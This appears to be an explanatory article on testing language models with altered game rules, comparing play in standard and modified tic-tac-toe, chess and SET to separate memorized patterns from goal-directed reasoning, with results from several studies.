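# Altered rules in familiar games as a test of recall and goal-directed play in language models

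## What an altered game can show about the player

Large language models are programs that learn to continue text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Their makers did not design them to play games, but they can play chess, tic-tac-toe and many others from a written description of the board. To test the models, researchers take a game that a model knows from its training text, change a rule, the starting position, the board or the payoffs, and compare how the model plays before and after the change. The ordinary version, which dominates the training text, is called the *default game*, and the changed version is called a *rule variant*.

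Models often play worse in the variant, but a lower score alone doesn't show why. The model may be repeating moves that suited the old game, or losing track of the pieces on an unusual board. It may be playing competently towards the old goal despite having read instructions that set a new one. The variant may also be harder for any player.

### How a language model comes to know a game

A language model is first trained to predict text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, until it becomes good at guessing each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Some of that text concerns games. The chess collection that *ChessGPT* (2023) assembled for training contains records of games, analysis, discussion, news, and annotated games that mix moves with remarks. The records use Portable Game Notation (PGN), a plain-text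 format that lists the moves in order. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022) draws on Chess.com, Stack Exchange and Reddit, and separates comments that only name a move from comments that judge it, compare it with another or explain the plan behind it. Training on such material exposes a model to both chess moves and many sentences about their purpose.

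Companies seldom disclose what their training text contains, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that the training data for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, included chess games in PGN. The chess games were all by players with an Elo rating of 1800 or more, which is good club strength. They record the moves people played, which were not always the best ones.

A language model can learn to play chess just by predicting moves. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) trained a standard language model with no prior knowledge of chess on 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess server. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages. They first trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters only on human games, without giving them the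 rules. Each move was written as four tokens: the piece, the square it left, the square it reached, and a flag for special cases such as check. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The models attempted puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution, and 0 otherwise.

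On easy puzzles, the reward training mostly amplified correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could make correct moves more likely even when the model had almost never made them before, but it also reinforced wrong moves. General-purpose models are also trained first on prediction and then with rewards, so their play could come partly from records of old games and partly from a procedure for working out moves.

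### Why good play in the default game proves little

*Recall* means choosing a move because it resembles what was played in similar positions in the training data. *Goal-directed play* means choosing a move because it is expected to achieve the goal under the current rules. In the default game, the two usually lead to the same move because the people who played the recorded games were trying to win.

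*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a position from the Ruy López, a very well-known opening, with Black to move. GPT-4o recommended advancing the a-pawn one square, a standard reply called the Morphy Defence, and so did GPT-5 when it had room to reason. Both could have copied the move from human games, but Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned only by playing against itself, chose it too. A baseline that picks legal moves at random chose the knight move that the strongest program in the comparison rated best.

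Longer games don't rule out recall, even though chess has roughly 10^43 possible positions and nobody can have memorized them. Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games and looked up every position in a database of more than 2.7 million master games. A high share of the early positions were in the database, but that share dropped quickly as the games went on. Recall in the sense used here, however, requires only that a position resemble familiar ones, and that can be enough to find good moves. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters, only on pairs of a position and its best move. On 300 checkmate puzzles, its best version found the right move in 84.6% of positions, compared with 27.9% for a ChessGPT model that had 3 billion parameters and was trained on far more varied chess text.

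Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the good puzzle scores of chess-trained language models. The comparison supports the slightly weaker claim that a system can score well without ever having read a rule of chess, so a high score does not prove that a model understands the game. The comparison does not show how the larger models get their answers. Because Tang kept the test positions out of the puzzle training set, KinGPT did more than look up stored answers, whether or not that counts as pattern-matching.

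The same caution applies to the general-purpose models of late 2026, which play standard chess respectably. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) rated two of them, at high reasoning effort, more than 450 and more than 600 points below its own specialist model, which reached 2,697 on the Lichess scale. Both still play at the level of a strong amateur. In *Game Arena* (2026), a tournament among ten leading models of February 2026, all ten favoured the Sicilian Defence. The organizers added a second test with varied openings, and the overall ranking stayed similar. The shared preference looks like a habit learned from shared text, though a player that calculated well might also choose the Sicilian, because it is a good opening. The weaker models also made more illegal moves as their games went on, which either fading recall or losing track of the pieces would explain.

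### Three kinds of alteration

Altering a game can help separate recall from calculation by creating cases where they recommend different moves. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) treats a task as a function *f_w* that turns an input *x* into an output *y* under a "world" *w*, the set of conditions in force. For example, ordinary addition assumes base 10. In base 9, the procedure of adding and carrying is the same, but many of the answers differ. A player that has the general procedure should do about as well in the new world, while one with habits tuned to the old world should do worse. This holds only if the task is about equally hard in both worlds, and changing a game's rules can easily change its difficulty.

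A game can be altered in three ways. Tic-tac-toe, in which X moves first and three in a row wins, has a clear example of each.

A *disguise* rewords or relabels a game and leaves every possible line of play the same. For example, tic-tac-toe can be disguised as a game in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, with no number used twice, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are written in a square with rows 2-7-6, 9-5-1 and 4-3-8, the winning triples are exactly its rows, columns and diagonals. The number version feels harder because players can't see these lines on a board, so a disguise can change how hard a game is to play.

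A *goal-preserving change* keeps the winning condition but changes how a player can reach it. For example, the edges of a tic-tac-toe board can be made to wrap around, so that a line leaving on the right comes back in on the left, and one leaving at the bottom comes back in at the top. Three in a line still wins, but there are more lines. *Transitive Avoidance Games* (2016) defines a line as the cells *x*, *x + y* and *x + 2y*, where *x* is the starting cell and *y* is a step that is taken twice. If the cells are numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, a step of one row down and two columns right leads from cell 1 to cell 6. The same step again runs off the right-hand edge, re-enters on the left and lands on cell 8. So 1-6-8 is a line, and so are 2-4-9, 2-6-7 and 3-4-8. In *Thresholds for Tic-Tac-Toe on Finite Affine Spaces*, Bastioni, Giannoni and Lobillo-Olmedo (2026) describe the same game,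 which has twelve winning lines instead of eight, and note that the first player can force a win in it, whereas ordinary tic-tac-toe is a draw with good play.

A *goal-altering change* modifies the winning condition or the payoffs. The simplest one keeps the board and the moves the same, but the player who completes three in a row loses.

The border between the last two kinds depends on how one describes the goal. If winning at tic-tac-toe means getting three in a line, wrapping the board's edges leaves the goal unchanged, but if it means completing one of eight listed triples, wrapping changes the goal by adding triples to the list. A model might have learned either description, and which one it learned affects how to interpret its failures.

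### Two positions and four players

In both positions below it is X's turn, and the digits mark free cells.

```
(a)   X  X  3        (b)   X  2  3
      4  O  6              O  5  X
      7  8  O              7  8  O
```

In position (a), three in a row loses, so taking cell 3 loses immediately instead of winning as it would in the default game. Position (b) has wrapped edges and the usual goal. Taking cell 8 wins by completing 1-6-8, which is not a line on the normal board. O threatens to win on its next turn by taking cell 2 to complete 2-4-9.

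Four imaginary players choose their moves in different ways. The recaller makes the move that people usually make in similar-looking positions. The usual-goal searcher reads the board and the new geometry correctly and looks ahead, but always tries to complete three in a row, whatever the instructions say about winning. The stated-goal searcher looks ahead in the same way but pursues the goal given in the instructions. The misreader also pursues the stated goal, but gets the position of the marks or the lines wrong.

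| Player | (a) Three in a row loses | (b) Edges wrap around | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recaller | 3, loses at once | 5, the customary centre; O wins on 2 | Default-game habits |
| Usual-goal searcher | 3, loses at once | 8, wins | Good moves for the wrong goal |
| Stated-goal searcher | 4, 6, 7 or 8, plays on | 8, wins | None here |
| Misreader | Any cell, perhaps 3 | Any cell, perhaps 8 | Scattered, some illegal |

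Cell 3 is a bad move in position (a), and a model could play it for any of four reasons, only some of which involve a wrong goal. The recaller and the usual-goal searcher would both play it. The misreader might too, because if it takes the X on cell 2 to be on cell 4, it will think the danger lies on cell 7 and see nothing wrong with cell 3. A player that never took in the new rule would also choose cell 3, so careful experiments check comprehension with an easy question about the changed rule.

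Among players that read the board correctly, failing (a) and solving (b) suggests the usual-goal searcher, because finding cell 8 takes some search on an unfamiliar board. Failing both suggests recall, or a player that searches but uses a fixed list of the old eight lines. The misreader can be identified by its errors, which have no consistent direction, include attempts to play on occupied cells, and also occur in the default game. Under the ordinary rules, the other three players all take cell 3 in position (a) and win, so running that position without the alteration is a valuable control that takes little effort.

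The two changes can also be combined. *Transitive Avoidance Games* studies wrapped boards on which completing a line loses. Playing cell 8 in position (b) then loses immediately, and the usual-goal searcher makes that move. The recaller still plays the centre, which avoids an immediate loss, but it does not choose that move by taking the new rules into account.

Each position has only five free cells, so a player can succeed by luck. In position (a), a player choosing at random avoids cell 3 four times out of five, so avoiding it reveals little. Playing cell 3 is more informative, because the recaller and the usual-goal searcher always do so, while a random player does so only one time in five. In position (b), success is the more informative result. All five cells lead to a draw with good play on the normal board, so the usual rules give no reason to prefer cell 8, and a random player picks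 it one time in five. The chance of a random player solving three different positions like (b) is 1 in 125.

In position (a), X loses whatever it does if O plays well. O answers 4 with 6 and 6 with 4, 7 with 8 and 8 with 7, never completes a line of its own, and leaves X with cell 3 at the end. A player that calculated everything and cared only about the final result could reasonably treat all five moves as equal and pick cell 3. The prediction in the table assumes that the stated-goal searcher prefers to stay in the game and give O a chance to go wrong. An experimenter who scored whole games from this position would record a loss for a perfect player and might blame its goal. Scoring the single move avoids that mistake, but still relies on the assumption that the searcher prefers to stay in the game. Formal measures of goal-directedness also have to allow for what a player could have achieved.

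### Measuring play in chess

Chess is too large for this kind of pencil work, so experimenters use a chess engine as referee, usually Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. The engine assigns each position a value in hundredths of a pawn, or centipawns. *Centipawn loss* is how much a move worsens the position by that evaluation. Pleiss and colleagues compute it from the mover's side as

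loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1,000),

so that a move as good as the engine's own costs nothing and no single disaster counts for more than ten pawns. They treat a loss under 10 as practically perfect and one far above 100 as a blunder. The pawn move in the Ruy López cost 13. An engine built for ordinary chess can referee only changes that leave the rules alone, such as a new starting position. A variant with different captures or a different way to win needs an engine that knows the variant.

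The *legal-move rate* is the share of a model's answers that the rules allow. It is evidence of whether the model can read the board and apply the rules, not of how good its strategy is. Experimenters sometimes include illegal moves in the other measure, as Pleiss and colleagues do by scoring each one as the full 1,000. A model that moved illegally in three positions out of ten and perfectly in the other seven would then average 300, the same as a model that lost about a bishop's value in every position, so the two measures are best read together.

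Most experiments present the position as a line of text in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN). Tang prints this one:

`3r4/6Rp/pk6/1p3B2/5N2/P3pbP1/1P5P/4K3 b - - 3 36`

The slashes separate the eight rows, starting from Black's side of the board. Digits count empty squares, capitals are White's pieces and small letters are Black's. The opening `3r4` means three empty squares, a black rook and four more empty squares. The fields after the board give the side to move, castling rights, any pawn that can be captured *en passant*, and two move counters. *Trust Functions* (2026) spells out these fields in words for its models. Here Black is to move and can checkmate at once by sliding that rook down to White's back row. A model has to decode all this before it can play, so it could make the same kind of mistake as the misreader. The line also doesn't show which rules apply. A position from a variant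 can look exactly like one from ordinary chess, and only the surrounding instructions distinguish them.

*Reasoning effort* is a setting for how much text a model may produce while working out an answer. Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5 at both minimal and moderate effort, and in practice a model at two effort settings is two different players. Current models also vary widely in how much text they produce. In the chess ratings of *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (November 2026), Gemini 4 Carbon used an average of 16,255 tokens per turn and Claude Fable 5.2 used 2,231, and Carbon was rated 333 points higher. The ratings alone don't show how much of that lead comes from the extra text and how much from knowing chess better. A model that fails a variant at minimal effort may well pass it when allowed more text.

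## Chess openings with knights and bishops swapped

Wu and colleagues established the usual form of this kind of test in 2023. They compared language models' performance on eleven tasks with their performance on altered versions of the same tasks. Two of the tasks are games, chess and the card game SET. The others include addition, running short computer programs, deduction, drawing and finding guitar chords. The study tested four models from early 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2, because the largest was not public.

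### One task in two worlds

In the notation *f_w*, *w* stands for the world. In the addition task, the world is the number base, so 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9.

Each question to the model has a part that describes the task and the particular case, and a part that describes the world. Wu and colleagues write the model's answer as

h(f, w, x) = the most probable answer, given prompt_f(f, x) and prompt_w(w).

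Accuracy is how often the model's answer equals the correct *f_w(x)*, measured separately in the default world and the changed world. The changed world can appear in the training text. Base 9 does, for example, though much less often than base 10.

The study pairs each task with a *comprehension check* to rule out that a model scores lower only because it didn't understand the description of the new world. The check is an easier task, *g_w*, that uses the same description of the world and has different answers in the original and new worlds. For base 9, the check asks which number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9, but 19 in base 10.

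Such checks are hard to design well, because a very easy one may show only that the model can repeat the instruction, while a harder one begins to test the same skill as the main task. In the drawing task, GPT-4 was asked for an upside-down picture of a house with a line at the top. It passed the check by flipping the line correctly, but it left the house upright.

### Judging whether an opening is legal

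In the chess task, the model reads an opening of four single moves, two by each side, and answers whether all of them are legal. The instructions add that the opening doesn't need to be a good one. In the variant, the knights and bishops of both colours swap places and everything else stays the same:

```
            a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
Usual       R  N  B  Q  K  B  N  R
Swapped     R  B  N  Q  K  N  B  R
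```

The swapped row is one of the starting positions of Chess960, a form of chess in which people play full games with the back-row pieces shuffled. The change is goal-preserving because checkmate still wins. Wu and colleagues used a program to generate 400 openings, half legal only from the usual position and half only from the swapped one, so guessing scores 50%.

The paper's printed example is 1. e4 e6 2. Be2 Bc5, which is legal from the standard starting position. White's first move clears e2, so the bishop on f1 can move there. Black's first move opens the diagonal from f8 to c5, so Black's bishop can move to c5.

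In the swapped position, the bishops start on b1, g1, b8 and g8, where unmoved pawns block all four, so neither Be2 nor Bc5 is possible. The variant's question keeps the same squares but names the pieces that now stand on the bishops' usual squares: 1. e4 e6 2. Nfe2 Nc5. N stands for knight, and the f specifies the knight on the f-file, because the one on c1 could also go to e2. A knight's move from f1 leads to d2, e3, g3 or h2, but not to e2. Neither of Black's knights can reach c5 either, so the answer is no.

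For the comprehension check, the experimenters asked where each of the eight knights and bishops starts and sampled 15 answers per piece. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of correct answers, first without a prompt to reason and then with the sentence "Let's think step by step." added.

| Model | Openings, usual places | Openings, swapped places | Check, usual | Check, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
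| GPT-4 | 73.8 / 87.8 | 50.0 / 53.6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.1 / 60.2 | 54.4 / 48.9 | 85.8 / 91.7 | 90.0 / 93.3 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.2 / 60.2 | 50.0 / 50.4 | 100 / 76.7 | 50.0 / 100 |
| PaLM-2 | 48.0 / 48.5 | 51.5 / 51.2 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 23.3 / 23.3 |

Only GPT-4's results are very informative, because PaLM-2 was guessing even in ordinary chess, and GPT-3.5 and Claude scored only slightly above chance there. GPT-4 dropped from 87.8% in ordinary chess to 53.6% with the pieces swapped. Pure guessing on 400 questions scores between about 45% and 55% in 95% of cases, so GPT-4's score in the variant is no better than chance. Yet it placed the swapped pieces correctly every time, so it could state the new starting position but could not use it to judge moves.

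It is less clear what GPT-4 did instead. Because the pieces were renamed, a model that ignored the swap could still get some answers right, even though each opening is legal from only one of the two positions. *Nfe2* is also illegal on the second move of an ordinary game, since no knight stands on the f-file, so a model that applied the usual rules would reject it and be right by accident. The same model would wrongly reject an opening that begins 1. Nb3, which is legal only from the swapped position. If most of the openings follow the printed pattern, such a model would answer "no" nearly every time and score about 50%, the same as a model that guesses. GPT-4 scored exactly 50.0% without step-by-step reasoning. The published table doesn't separate the "yes" answers from the "no" answers, but Wu and colleagues released the models' responses, so anyone could count them.

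The test measures knowledge of the rules, not goals. The model has no opponent to beat, and the quality of the opening doesn't matter. GPT-4's ability to recognize legal moves depended heavily on the usual starting position, but that doesn't show whether it would have tried to give checkmate from the swapped one. If it lost full games from the swapped position, the losses would not be evidence of a wrong goal, because a player that can't tell which moves are legal will do badly whatever its goal.

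### SET with one rule inverted

The SET task is closer to a test of goals, because the model has to produce something that wins. Each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number from 1 to 3. Three cards form a set if each attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. Wu and colleagues laid out twelve cards that contained exactly one set, named two of its cards, and asked for the third. In the variant, the rule for number is inverted, so exactly two of the three cards must share a number. This alters the goal, because it changes which trios win.

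In the printed example, the two given cards are 2-green-oval-open and 1-green-diamond-solid. Under the usual rules, the missing card must be green like the others and have the missing shape (squiggle), shading (striped) and number (3), so only one card in the deck fits. Under the inverted rule, the number must be 1 or 2, so two cards fit and the model has to look for the one on the table.

In the comprehension check, the model classifies three cards as a set or not a set. Cards numbered 1, 2 and 3 that satisfy the other rules form a set in the ordinary game but not in the variant. This table's cells have the same layout as before.

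| Model | Missing card, usual rule | Missing card, inverted rule | Check, usual | Check, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 / 100 | 21 / 61 | 89 / 100 | 74 / 96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73 / 37 | 4 / 7 | 68 / 77 | 55 / 78 |
| Claude 1.3 | 55 / 64 | 21 / 35 | 92 / 59 | 62 / 65 |
| PaLM-2 | 55 / 62 | 17 / 13 | 67 / 47 | 68 / 46 |

Guessing is right one time in ten among the ten other cards and half the time on the check, so most of the check scores are too low to rule out misunderstanding. The exception is GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, which scored 96% on the check but still got 39 of the 100 variant questions wrong. It made no mistakes in the ordinary game.

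Part of that drop may come from the added difficulty. In the ordinary game, a player can work out the missing card without looking at the table, but in the variant it has to compare two candidates with the cards on display. The wrong answers would help show how much this matters. In the printed example, a model still pursuing the old goal would name the card with the number 3, while a model that understood the new goal but searched carelessly would name whichever of the two fitting cards is not on the table. The accuracy scores do not separate these errors.

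GPT-4 did much worse under both rules when it had to find more of the set's three cards. Given one card, it succeeded 24% of the time under the usual rule and 6% under the inverted one. Given none, it succeeded 15% and 3% of the time. Its perfect score in the main test thus came from completing a set, which is much easier than finding a whole set.

### Common variants and worked examples

The size of the drop depends on how common the changed conditions are. In two-digit addition without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 100% in base 10, 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but only 38.4% in base 11 and 23.4% in base 9. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to 10, but bases 8 and 16 appear far more often in text because programmers use them. Guitar tunings showed a similar pattern. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 found 42.5% of chords on a normally tuned guitar and 25.8% in "drop D", a popular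 tuning that lowers one string. It found 10.0% in an unusual tuning that changed two strings.

Wu and colleagues see a memorization-like effect here, which means that a game variant can't simply be classed as familiar or new. The swapped chess position belongs to a real form of chess, and the training text probably contains some games that start from it. A model could do better on a popular variant than on an obscure one that is no harder, because its training text contained more about the popular one.

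Models that do better on the default version of a task mostly do better on the changed version too, and whatever makes the default version harder usually makes the changed one harder. This is evidence that some of the models' skill transfers between versions, because stored answers for the default version alone would not help with the changed one.

When GPT-4 added four-digit numbers instead of two-digit ones, using step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in base 10 to memorized answers, which don't become harder to recall as the sums grow. But a model can hardly have stored the sums of all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. A well-practised routine that works reliably only in base 10 seems a better explanation. Similarly, a model might have a real procedure for checking chess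 moves, but one that relies on the pieces starting in their usual places.

The study tested worked examples only in arithmetic, where they helped a great deal. With sixteen solved sums in the prompt, GPT-4 improved from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and from 56.5% to 86.9% in base 11. In base 8 it reached 99.9%, the same as in base 10. The gains were levelling off by then, and the experimenters doubt that more examples would close the remaining gaps. Still, a model that learns to add in base 9 from sixteen examples was already close to being able to do it. The experimenters gave GPT-4 no solved openings from the swapped chess position, so its score there may understate how well it could do after a few examples.

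### Reasoning and reciting together

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist in the same model, in proportions that vary with the task. This fits most of the scores well, since most are above chance under the changed conditions and nearly all are below those under the default conditions. The chess task fits less well, because GPT-4 showed no sign of carrying anything over from standard chess.

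The researchers also warn that a changed task can make a model look worse than it is. It is hard to guarantee that the changed task is as difficult as the original, and there may be no objective way to measure difficulty. Base 11 has an extra digit, for example, and sums in base 9 are on average slightly longer. Later studies of logic puzzles try to control difficulty more strictly. A model asked to name the notes of a well-known tune in an unusual key might recall the tune in its usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. A model playing chess could likewise recall the usual board and then swap the pieces in its working. The researchers reply that needing the extra step is itself a sign that the model relies on the default. That is reasonable, but a model that makes a mistake while taking the extra step is still different from one that has no general procedure.

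The test can also overstate a model's ability if the training text contains the supposedly unusual conditions, or if the model translates the problem back into its default form and recalls the answer. For example, if a logic problem replaces dogs with headphones, changing the word back restores the familiar problem. This doesn't work for the swapped chess position, because exchanging the names of the knights and bishops would restore the usual layout, but the pieces would then move in the wrong way.

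People might also do worse from an unfamiliar position if they had to answer quickly. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people would recover if they had enough time to think and revise, and they concede that their set-up may not have given the models an equivalent chance. GPT-4's prompt included a single sentence encouraging it to reason, while current models can write thousands of words before they answer.

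### Newer models

There appears to be no published rerun of the swapped-piece or inverted-SET task on a 2025 or 2026 model, so these scores describe only 2023 models. The closest later evidence comes from arithmetic, and it suggests that models fail some tasks under altered rules because they don't work carefully. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, gave sums in unusual number bases to small models trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. By default, the small models mostly went straight to an answer. When the researchers forced the response to begin with a word such as "Okay", the models checked and revised their steps, and performance rose by up to 60%.

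Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, even with ten-digit numbers. In base-7 multiplication, which changes both the operation and the base, the models left an average of 40% of problems unsolved. Base-7 addition changes only the base, and there the smallest DeepSeek model got 8% of three-digit sums right at the first attempt and 98% right at least once in 32. It could do the sums, but very unreliably, so a test that allowed one attempt would have made it look almost incapable.

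Newer work also shows that altered problems need to be worded as carefully as they are scored. *GSM-Symbolic*, a well-known study of school mathematics, had reported large drops in accuracy when problems were altered, for instance by adding irrelevant details. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test on three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and found the same drops at first. The drops shrank drastically once the ambiguous problems were removed, because it was often reasonable for the models to use the added information. Ambiguity is less likely to explain the chess result, since GPT-4 got a perfect score on the comprehension check.

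*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) contains the closest later test with an altered chess set-up. It removed or replaced one piece in images of the starting position and asked models to count the pieces. Three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored above 26%, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored below 10%. Extra reasoning seems to help a model notice that a familiar board has changed, although the task also depends on visual perception and involves no judgement about moves.

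The only test for SET is an informal one that uses the ordinary game and a single layout. In *Playing Set*, o3-mini found all five sets after about four minutes, DeepSeek-R1 found three and GPT-4o found one. GPT-4 mostly failed to find sets unaided in 2023, but at least one later model had this skill, which the inverted game builds on. One layout with the usual rules can't show whether that model would also drop the old rule for numbers when told to.

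## Ordinary chess from unfamiliar positions and on turned boards

Two studies keep every rule of chess and change only the position on the board, so researchers can still use Stockfish to judge the moves. One uses positions that no normal game would reach, and the other turns or mirrors the board. These tests cannot show whether a model is pursuing the wrong goal, because the stated goal is still the usual one, checkmate. They can help separate recall from calculation only if the unfamiliar positions are no harder than normal ones.

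### Three classes of position

Pleiss and colleagues built three sets of 500 positions. The *familiar* positions are openings that occur at least 1,000 times in the Lichess database of master games. For the *random-move* positions, a program played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position already in the database. These positions look strange but keep most of their pieces and much of the usual pawn structure.

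For the *random-placement* positions, the program put both kings and up to ten more pieces per side on random squares. It placed fewer pawns than a normal set contains, because many of the patterns that players recognize are in the pawn structure. It rejected impossible positions, such as those with a pawn on the back row, and positions where the game was already over.

Each model received the position as a FEN line and had to give its best move with a reason of at most three sentences. The GPT models' answers date from autumn 2025. Each cell in the table shows, in order, the percentage of illegal moves, the average centipawn loss with each illegal move counted as 1,000, and the average loss over legal moves alone.

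| Model | Familiar | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% / 648 / 54 | 82.4% / 893 / 394 | 95.8% / 989 / 749 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% / 175 / 36 | 28.0% / 514 / 325 | 67.6% / 849 / 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.0% / 56 / 26 | 21.0% / 441 / 292 | 65.0% / 838 / 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate effort | 0% / 9 / 9 | 0% / 70 / 70 | 12.4% / 287 / 186 |

These figures use moves written as a pair of squares, such as e2e4. The models also gave each move in the usual short notation. When scored on those moves instead, GPT-5 at moderate effort lost 11.7 centipawns in familiar positions and 298.8 in random-placement ones.

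In March 2026 the researchers added Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at their lowest reasoning settings. Both made more illegal moves as the positions became less familiar. Claude's illegal-move rate rose from 2.2% to 17.0% and then to 72.0%, though the last figure needs a large correction.

Among the GPT models with little or no reasoning, only GPT-5 in familiar positions did better than a player that picks legal moves at random, which never incurs the penalty of 1,000 for illegal moves. With illegal moves left out, GPT-5 at minimal effort lost about a quarter as much as the random player in familiar positions, but it had no advantage in random-placement positions. This comparison is a little uneven, because the model's average covers only the positions where it found a legal move, while the random player's average covers all of them.

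By contrast, GPT-5 at moderate effort made no illegal moves in 500 random-move positions and lost an average of 70 centipawns per move, less than a pawn. None of those positions appears in the master database, so the model must have some way of choosing moves in positions it hasn't seen. The average loss in random-placement positions fell by only about 150 centipawns from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 at minimal effort. Raising GPT-5's effort to moderate cut it by another 550.

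### Two ways to measure the benefit of reasoning

Pleiss and colleagues define the generalization gap as a ratio:

R = average loss in unfamiliar positions / average loss in familiar positions

A ratio of 1 means that a model plays equally well in both kinds of position. GPT-5 played better in both with more reasoning. Between minimal and moderate effort, the difference between its losses in random-placement and familiar positions shrank from about 780 centipawns to about 280. The ratio rose from about 15 to 31 only because the loss in familiar positions had fallen almost to zero.

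The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the familiar loss, because that denominator is so small. In short notation the familiar loss is 11.7 centipawns instead of 9.3. No chess player would notice that difference, but it helps lower the ratio from 31 to about 25.

The same problem affects the finding that reasoning helps less per token in unfamiliar positions. At moderate effort, GPT-5 used an average of 3,426 tokens on a familiar position, 11,800 on a random-move position and 16,953 on a random-placement one. Pleiss and colleagues measure improvement as a percentage, which makes each token about nine times as effective in familiar positions as in random-placement ones. The order reverses when improvement is measured in centipawns. A thousand tokens saved roughly 13 centipawns in familiar positions, 31 in random-move ones and 33 in random-placement ones.

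Measuring improvement in percentages favours the familiar positions, while centipawns favour the strange ones, because a model that loses only 56 centipawns at minimal effort has little room to improve. GPT-5 needed far more text in strange positions and still played worse there, but this does not show that reasoning merely helps a model to retrieve what it already knows.

### Harder positions and kings in check

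Besides being less familiar, the random-placement positions contain about 24 pawns' worth of material per side, compared with 39 in the familiar positions, and their exposed kings and scattered pieces make them mostly a test of short, forcing calculations. Pleiss and colleagues accept that their study can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of these other differences. They argue that nobody could build a position that is both rare in the training text and ordinary in structure, because odd structure makes a position rare. To test the cause directly, an experimenter would have to control the training data, which is practical only with small networks trained on chess alone.

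Dividing a model's loss by the random player's loss adjusts for how much a random move loses in each class of position, but not for how hard it is to find a good move.

For this reason, the researchers put more weight on illegal moves than on centipawn loss. Anyone might need more time to find a strong move on a strange board, and might choose a weaker one if time is short. But the rules for legal moves are the same in every position, and applying them takes a limited number of steps and no judgement. A player that knows the rules should therefore be slower in a strange position, but should not make more illegal moves.

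This is a good argument, but one number in the paper's appendix weakens it. The side to move is in check in 54.0% of the random-placement positions, compared with 3.4% of the random-move positions and 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must get out of it immediately, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. At moderate effort, GPT-5 made an illegal move in 21.9% of the random-placement positions with a check (about 59 of 270) and 0.9% of those without one (about 2 of 230).

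Nearly all of GPT-5's remaining illegal moves involved a single rule. Only two of the 500 familiar positions tested that rule, so a model that ignored checks completely would have made few extra illegal moves there. Part of the steep rise in illegal moves therefore comes from testing a weak skill much more often. The weaker models also had trouble beyond this rule. Even in positions without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% after random placement.

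In one printed example of these errors, White is in check but has a pawn one step from becoming a queen. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn and GPT-5 at minimal effort captured something with a knight, but both moves are illegal because they leave the king in check. GPT-5 at moderate effort got out of check with a capture that threw away the win, a loss of 992 centipawns. The right move was to step aside with the king, after which Black can't stop the pawn.

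Models also overlook checks in ordinary games. *Game Arena* lists failing to answer a check as a frequent error among its weaker players. Part of the reason may be that written game records mark each check with a plus sign, while a FEN line does not. A model that reads only the FEN has to work out whether any enemy piece is attacking its king.

The way a model splits up text could add to the difficulty, because a strange FEN line may break into less familiar tokens than a common one. Pleiss and colleagues respond that a robust player should then be able to read the line character by character. That is a fair standard for robustness, but a model that failed in this way would be misreading the board, which is a different fault from being unable to calculate.

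### Claude's unfinished answers

Claude's 72.0% is too uncertain to compare with the other models' rates. Anthropic's interface requires a limit on answer length, which the researchers set at 1,024 tokens. The limit cut off 201 of Claude's 1,500 answers (13.4%), 200 of them for random-placement positions. All 201 began with free-text reasoning, although the instructions asked for only the move in a fixed format. The researchers counted a cut-off answer without a legal move as an illegal move.

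Those answers broke the instructions, but they don't show that Claude would have broken the rules of chess. Of the 300 random-placement answers it finished, 163 (54.3%) were illegal moves. These may not be a fair sample, because Claude may have started to reason on the positions it found hardest. If it had found a legal move in every unfinished case, its illegal-move rate over all 500 positions would have been about 33%. The true figure could lie anywhere between that and roughly 72%. The decline is real, because even the lowest figure is well above the 17.0% for random-move positions.

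Other chess tests have had the same trouble. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a set of 100 positions. An outside audit found that several Claude configurations often used up their token budgets without submitting a move. Since October 2026, the test has prompted a model to continue when it reaches its output limit, and asked for an immediate move if the whole budget runs out.

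### Chess masters and scattered pieces

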